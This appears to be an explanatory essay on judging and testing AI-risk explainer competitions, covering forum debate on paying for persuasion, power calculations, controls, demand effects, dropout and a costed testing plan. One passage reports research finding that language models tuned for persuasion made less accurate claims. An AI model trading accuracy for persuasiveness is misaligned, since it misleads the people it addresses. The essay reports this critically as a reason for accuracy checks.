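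Some evidence points the other way. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and lay people predicted how well seven messages would encourage Americans to wear masks. Their predictions correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the lay people, but all the groups overestimated the effects. So expertise may help rank messages, but experts who predict that a film will change thousands of minds are probably too optimistic.

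A message can also get good ratings but improve little on existing messages. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors early in the COVID-19 pandemic* tested four messages after pre-tests in which people rated several messages as more persuasive than a control. All four raised people's intention to follow health advice compared with no message, but none consistently beat a standard public health message. A competition should therefore require even the judges' favorite entry to beat a good existing explainer.

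Most of these studies compared short and often similar messages. Competition entries differ much more, and judges can surely tell a well-made film from one that viewers will abandon. They can probably screen out weak entries well but are poor at ranking the strong ones by their effect on audiences. Organisers therefore have more reason to trust a panel's selection of ten finalists than its choice among them.

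### The objection to paying for persuasion

Even if judges could reliably pick the most persuasive entry, it would be unclear whether they should reward it. Readers of a forum post announcing the 2022 arguments competition debated this at length.

One reader complained that the competition paid for arguments designed to convince people, whether or not they were true. He also objected that it paid for arguments on only one side and asked for one-liners. He accepted that it might be worth running anyway, but thought organisers could keep most of its value by asking for fast, memorable communication instead of persuasion.

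Some people replied that this was how politics works. They argued that if AI threatens everyone and careful reasoning has failed to persuade those in power, it would be strange to refuse on principle to use slogans. Another reader answered that the same reasoning would excuse almost anything political movements commonly do.

The organisers' rules gave them a better defence. In *$20k in prizes AI safety arguments competition*, they said they would divide the money according to effectiveness and "epistemic soundness" (roughly, how well an argument supports its conclusion) and would reject anything misleading. One of them explained that they wanted the sound arguments that were also effective. These rules answer the complaint about truth if the judges apply them strictly, but they don't answer the one about one-sidedness, because a collection of true statements can still leave out everything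 that counts against its conclusion.

Several readers suggested rewarding arguments from the other side too, and one proposed giving half the prize money to arguments that the danger is small or that work on it can wait. A critic objected that this would fund arguments for the opposition to use, and that the two sets of arguments might cancel out. Someone else replied that they would cancel out only if both sides had equally good arguments. An organiser said he might open the contest to both sides, but the collection the Center for AI Safety released consisted of arguments for the importance of AI safety.

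The most practical suggestion was to pay for refutations of the entries. An organiser with $20,000 could set aside $2,000 for the best criticisms of the shortlisted entries and collect them before the final vote. This would expose errors the judges had missed and show which objections a good explainer needs to answer. It would cost little even if every entry was sound.

Another reader proposed rewarding explanation directly by having people see an entry and then take a multiple-choice test on how someone worried about AI would reason. The test would measure understanding, so a person could score full marks while still disagreeing with the conclusion.

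The forum's moderators also took the announcement off its front page, where posts are supposed to explain rather than persuade. They didn't mean this as a judgment on the competition. One reader who supported the complaint said that some projects are worth doing despite that penalty.

### Why accuracy needs its own check

Experiments with chatbots strengthen the complaint. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade people on 707 political issues. The three experiments involved 76,977 participants, and the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

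Further training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more so. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gain to the models' ability to find and use large amounts of information quickly.

Film-makers and writers may be less likely than language models to distort facts, but many entrants now use AI to help write their scripts, and one who asks for the most convincing version possible could get a script with more errors. A script packed with facts may also impress a judge who has no time to check them. If persuasive entries do tend to contain more errors, the entries a panel ranks highest for persuasion will have more errors than those in the middle. This is another reason to check the finalists before the vote and to set a minimum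 for accuracy.

### Whether anyone tested the winners

The organisers of the 2022 arguments competition promised to test the entries on the three intended audiences, but the Center for AI Safety reported no such test when it released the winning arguments that August. It may have run one later or in private, but no published result seems to exist.

The Future of Life Institute's competitions have no published test either. The institute published the judges' comments for Superintelligence Imagined but no data from viewers. Wagner, a finalist in its worldbuilding contest, wrote in *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest* that the institute invited the public to read the twenty finalists' entries and send comments. He also recommended his favourites in that post. Comments from people who choose to read and reply can help an author revise, but they can't show whether people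 learned anything from an entry.

To find unusually persuasive people to compare with AI, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) selected the top performers from a preregistered persuasion tournament. An explainer competition could also use measured results in its last round. The judges would choose six finalists from the entries that passed the accuracy check, and lay readers' scores on a test of understanding would decide which finalist won the largest prize.

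## Testing whether a message works

A competition that lets lay readers' scores decide its largest prize needs a test that separates a good explainer from a lucky one. A campaign choosing between two scripts needs the same. The right design is a randomised survey experiment, and the organiser makes most of the important decisions before anyone sees a message:

1. Choose one main outcome. With twenty outcomes, about one will look like a success at the usual 5% level even if the message does nothing.
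2. Register the plan. Post the outcome, sample size and analysis on a public registry, so that nobody can quietly change them after seeing the answers.
3. Assign people to messages at random.
4. Give a control group a message of about the same length on another subject.
5. Measure understanding as well as concern, using questions with right answers.
6. Ask the same people again a few weeks later.
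7. Publish the result, even if the message had no effect.

The length of the control message matters because people may respond to length itself. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* reports an experiment comparing a video, a long text with pictures, a plain long text and a short text. All three long versions shifted policy preferences more than the short one, and the video did no better than the plain long text. A ten-minute film that has a larger effect than a single paragraph may therefore do so because it is longer.

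What a test can show also depends on the choice of control. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Americans spend about six minutes writing a story, with help from an AI system, about how cuts to science funding might affect their own lives. One comparison group read an expert's story on science funding, and another used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The personal story raised support for funding by 0.16 standard deviations compared with the expert's story, but by only 0.10 compared with the unrelated writing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only the first comparison, the researchers could have reported a success without seeing that the expert's story may have done little to raise support.

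### How many people a test needs

EGAP's guide for researchers, *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, explains that the difference between two groups is the effect of the message plus random noise. The sample has to be large enough for the effect to stand out from the noise.

Researchers often express an effect as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how spread out individual answers are. If answers on a 100-point scale of concern have a standard deviation of 25, a 5-point difference is a d of 0.2.

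Power is the chance that a test will detect an effect that exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. With n people in each group, chance alone makes the difference between the averages vary by about √(2/n) standard deviations. A result counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 times that amount, and the true effect has to be another 0.84 times larger for 80% of tests to pass:

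d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n), which gives n = 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect size (d) of 0.2 takes about 390 people in each group. Detecting one of 0.1 takes about 1,570 in each group, because halving the effect size quadruples the sample needed.

In the main AI Impacts poll, about 45 people read each argument. By the same formula, groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. If the standard deviation of the changes in people's answers was 10 percentage points (an assumption), the poll could reliably separate two arguments only if one raised answers by at least 6 points more than the other. The average rise was 1.3 points, so the ranking of the arguments is probably mostly noise.

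Small tests also exaggerate the effects they find. With 45 people per group, a difference must reach about 0.41 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.1, every significant result in the right direction will be at least four times the true size. When researchers publish only their successes, others see only these inflated figures, which is the practical reason to publish null results.

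Organisers can save money by asking the main question before and after the message in every group, because they then need fewer people. Asking twice removes much of the variation that comes from people starting with different views. If r is the correlation between the two answers, the required sample shrinks to about 1 − r² of its original size, so a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves it. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) cites an estimate that detecting an effect of d = 0.2 takes about 1,000 people in total if researchers ask once, but 200 to 600 if they ask twice.

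The usual worry about asking people the same question twice is that they will stick to their first answer. Jordan and colleagues tested this by running six well-known experiments with 13,163 Americans, both asking once and asking twice. Asking twice made effects look slightly smaller, but the gain in precision usually outweighed this.

### What effect to expect

The formula is useful only if the organiser has a realistic value for d. Political campaigns are a good source, because they test many messages and care about small differences. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning American campaigns ran on 617 video advertisements in 2018 and 2020, through the testing company Swayable. The control groups watched a public service video on a subject such as smoking. The researchers had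 every eligible experiment, including the failures.

The average advertisement changed vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in 2018, 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race and 1.2 points in other 2020 races. The table compares the largest and smallest of these averages with other persuasion effects, including two from earlier sections. It assumes that voting is a yes-or-no choice with a standard deviation of 50 points and that researchers question each participant only once.

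| Comparison | Effect (d) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement against unrelated video, 2020 presidential race | 0.016 | About 61,000 |
| Advertisement against unrelated video, 2018 | 0.046 | About 7,400 |
| Personal story against expert's story, science funding | 0.16 | About 610 |
| Two versions of the same message, typical difference | 0.20 | About 390 |
| Frightening message against a milder one or none | 0.29 | About 190 |
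| Personal story against unrelated writing, satellite security | 0.67 | About 35 |

An explainer about loss of control should have a larger effect than a presidential advertisement, since most voters already know a lot about the candidates. Ashkinaze and colleagues' results fit this. Among people who knew little about science funding, the personal story raised support by 0.32 standard deviations more than the expert's story, while among those who knew more it made almost no difference. The effects on attitudes were much larger for satellite security, which the researchers consider a less polarising issue. However, they had changed the attitude questions between the two studies, which may explain part of the difference.

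Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised belief in an AI catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which is typical for such a scale, the effect size (Cohen's d) is about 0.2. An organiser could reasonably plan for an effect of that size immediately after people read a message, and should distrust a small study that reports a much larger effect.

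### Reading the direction of change

Researchers can also count how many people moved each way. In the main AI Impacts poll, about 100 people raised their stated probability and 75 lowered it. If the arguments did nothing and each person who changed was equally likely to go up or down, the changes would behave like 175 coin tosses. A standard calculation compares the gap with the variation expected from coins:

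z = (100 − 75) / √(100 + 75) = 1.89

If the arguments had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur in about 6 of every 100 such polls, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.06. This is weak evidence that the arguments raised people's estimates, and it just misses the usual threshold of 0.05. It does not mean there is a 94% chance that the arguments worked.

In the first round, where each argument was followed by counterarguments that went unanswered, 21 people went down and 7 went up. The same calculation gives a z of 2.65, and 28 coin flips would split that unevenly only about once in 100 tries (p ≈ 0.01). The evidence of a direction is stronger here, despite the much smaller sample, because three to one is far more lopsided than four to three.

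Even so, the group that read about music would be a better comparison than coin tosses, because people who give a high probability the first time may tend to give a lower one when asked again, whatever they read in between.

### How the answer format changes the answer

AI Impacts collected probabilities through a text box, a slider or a set of buttons showing ranges. Before reading anything, people who used the buttons gave substantially lower probabilities. Nathan Young, who helped run the polls, suggested that buttons for "<1%" and "1-5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

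The format also affected how often people changed their answers. Slider users changed theirs most often, while button users changed theirs about as often as people typing a number. AI Impacts found this second result surprising. Buttons should hide many changes, because someone who moves from 8% to 20% has to type a different number but can press the same 5–25% button.

Converting ranges back into numbers causes another problem. AI Impacts used roughly the geometric mean of each range, which for 5–25% is about 11% (√(5 × 25)), whereas the midpoint is 15%. Kestin and Soares used midpoints in the Harvard survey, so a change from 59% to 61% would count as a 20-point rise, and a change from 41% to 59% would count as no change.

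The wording of a question also adds noise to the answers. One reader of AI Impacts' post said they would have found the question hard to answer because "substantially disempowered" could mean many things, some of them not especially bad. Another reader pointed out that people often find changes in probability confusing and suggested a scale from 0 to 10.

A text box is probably the best way to ask people for a probability, since it doesn't suggest an answer and people can easily give the same answer again. Whatever format the organiser picks, every group should use it both before and after the message. Otherwise a switch from a slider to buttons could look like a fall in concern.

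### Demand effects

Random assignment doesn't remove demand effects, since someone who has just watched an alarming film about AI can easily guess which answer the researcher expects.

Experiments suggest that people in online surveys are less likely than one might fear to give the answers they think researchers want. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five experimental designs from political science with more than 12,000 participants, and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. This didn't change the results, and even paying people to give the expected answers didn't consistently produce them. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tried to manipulate the results of four classic economic comparisons, but could not eliminate or reverse any of the effects. De Quidt, Vesterlund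 and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) offers a less comforting explanation: participants may ignore hints about the researcher's aims because they aren't paying much attention to the survey. If so, they are probably also ignoring part of the message, so the test will underestimate its effect on an attentive reader.

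Even small demand effects can matter. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments that deliberately pushed participants towards particular answers in eleven standard tasks. The resulting limits on the effect averaged 0.13 standard deviations. De Quidt and colleagues call this modest, but it is more than half of the 0.2 standard deviations by which an AI explainer might shift responses. Ordinary surveys don't push people so hard, so the distortion in them should be smaller.

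A well-chosen control message removes some of the remaining bias from people guessing the expected answer. The AI Impacts polls did this well. They introduced the control, the music argument, in the same way as the real arguments, so people who read it could guess the expected answer as easily as everyone else.

These experiments give little reassurance to someone who surveys a room just after a speech, or who asks friends whether a text worried them, as Wilson did in his pilot. Questions with right answers are safer in these settings, because people who want to please still can't answer correctly unless they know the answer.

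### Regression to the mean and dropout

Answers that are extreme by chance tend to be less extreme the next time, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose 100 people all think the risk is about 20%, but on any given day half say 10% and half say 30%. If a researcher picks out the apparent sceptics who said 10% and asks them again, half will say 10% and half 30%, so their average estimate will double to 20% even though they have seen no message.

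When a video appears to double its most sceptical viewers' estimates of AI risk, the whole increase may be regression to the mean, because people who give unusually low answers tend to give higher ones when asked again. A control group solves the problem, since regression will raise its sceptics' estimates by the same amount.

Dropout can create a false effect even after random assignment. Suppose 400 people start a film and their concern averages 5 out of 10. The 80 least interested, whose concern averages 2, stop watching halfway. The average among the remaining 320 is 5.75, although nobody has changed their mind. If nobody drops out of the control group, the film will seem to have raised concern by 0.75 points.

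Organisers should record everyone who starts, compare how many finish in each group and try to get final answers even from people who stopped watching. Hewitt and colleagues could fully check whether dropout differed between groups in 22 of the political experiments. About 4% of people left after being assigned a video. Only one experiment showed a clear effect of the video on who finished, which is about as many as chance would produce. Those videos were short advertisements, and a half-hour film will lose far more people.

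### Whether the effect lasts

Most of the effects described so far were measured by questioning people within minutes of the message. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on American campaigns and found that routine contact with voters in general elections had no effect on average. Contact long before election day sometimes persuaded people when researchers measured the effect immediately, but it tended to fade, according to a summary by PoliSciData.

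*What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) describes one of the exceptions. A group in Oregon used a survey to find voters who supported abortion rights, then sent them a leaflet saying that their senator did not. The leaflet changed how they voted. It gave them a relevant fact about something they already cared about, and an explainer can try to do the same.

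Effects measured in a survey also shrink outside it, because people skip or half-watch messages that a survey would show them. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* quotes the conversion used by Hewitt and colleagues, in which a 1.51-point effect in a survey corresponds to about 0.015 points in the field. This hundredfold drop is for political advertising and may be very different for a film that people choose to watch.

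The effects of different messages may fade at different rates, so a frightening clip that wins on the day might lose to a clear explanation a month later. Hewitt and colleagues note that there is little evidence on how such differences work. An organiser can only find out for a particular set of entries by asking people again after about four weeks.

### How much testing several messages helps

Testing is worthwhile only if some messages work much better than others. Among the political advertisements, the standard deviation of the true effects was about half the average effect. In 2018, for example, the average was 2.3 points and the standard deviation was 1.4 (the errata correct the article's figure of 1.5).

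If effects follow a bell curve, the best of five messages will on average be 1.16 standard deviations better than the average message. Across the three sets of elections, the standard deviation was typically 0.51 times the average effect, so the best of five would be about 59% more effective than the average message. The best of two would be about 29% more effective and the best of ten about 78%, so most of the benefit comes from testing the first few messages.

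These gains assume that the test always identifies the best message. If the test's random error is as large as the real differences between messages, the gain from testing five messages falls from 59% to about 42%, which is still much better than picking one at random.

Hewitt and colleagues simulated a Senate campaign with $5 million to spend. Without testing, the campaign would win 25,000 votes, at an assumed $200 per vote. Testing several advertisements first would add about 15,200. With $1 million, testing would add only about 1,600 votes to the 5,000 won without it, because a smaller campaign can afford fewer tests and has less advertising to improve.

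The researchers assumed in their simulation that the messages that do best in surveys also do best on air, which has hardly been tested. Four of the eight have a financial interest in Swayable, which sells these tests. But the case for testing doesn't depend on the exact number of votes. The researchers also found that the relationship between an advertisement's success and features such as its tone, emotion and type of messenger changed from one election to the next. An organiser therefore can't replace testing by copying the style of an advertisement that worked before.

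### A plan for testing five winners

Suppose a competition has five winning explainers, each taking about ten minutes to read or watch. The organiser wants to know whether to spend money distributing one of them.

The organiser needs six groups, one for each winner and a control group whose members get either a ten-minute article or a ten-minute video on an unrelated scientific subject. Everyone takes a ten-question test of understanding at the start and again four weeks later, and the later score is the main outcome. The organiser records concern, support for a named rule and stated probability as secondary outcomes, and includes a few questions to catch false beliefs, such as the belief that all experts expect extinction.

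Comparing five entries with the control at the 5% level would give up to a 23% chance of at least one false success. Requiring p to be below 0.01 for each entry keeps the total chance to about 5%, but raises the 15.7 in the formula to 23.4. The sample size then follows in three steps:

- Detecting a d of 0.2 takes 23.4 / 0.04, or about 585 people per group.
- If scores at the start and end have a correlation of 0.7, about 300 are enough.
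- If a quarter of people don't return after four weeks, the organiser has to recruit 400 per group, or 2,400 in total.

The practitioners' price in the political study was $2.50 per person, but advertisements are shorter than these explainers. The prices below are assumptions.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, to find confusing questions | 50 people × $4 | $200 |
| First session, about 15 minutes | 2,400 people × $4 | $9,600 |
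| Follow-up, about 5 minutes | 1,800 people × $1.50 | $2,700 |
| Analyst | Fixed fee | $2,500 |
| **Total** | | **$15,000** |

This is about a fifth of the prize money for Superintelligence Imagined. An organiser who can't afford to test five entries properly should test only two, to the same standard.

An entry passes if its audience scores higher than the control group after four weeks, with p below 0.01, and holds no more false beliefs. With these numbers, passing requires a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is two questions, that is equivalent to three in ten people getting one more question right. A gain that small justifies putting the explainer on a website and offering it to teachers, but paid promotion would require a larger gain. An explainer can pass without making people more concerned. For a campaign, the main outcome would instead be policy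 support or signatures.

The test will usually be too small to show which of two passing entries works better. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between their effects would take about 800 people in each group at the follow-up, even at the 5% level, so the organiser might as well distribute the shorter one.

The top entry will probably have had some luck, so the organiser should test it again on new people before paying for promotion. Testing it against a control, with 270 people in each group, would cost about $2,800 before the analyst's fee. Adding a third group that sees a good existing explainer would raise that to about $4,200, and might show that the explainer works just as well as the entry. If no entry passes, the organiser should publish that result and keep the promotion money for the next competition.
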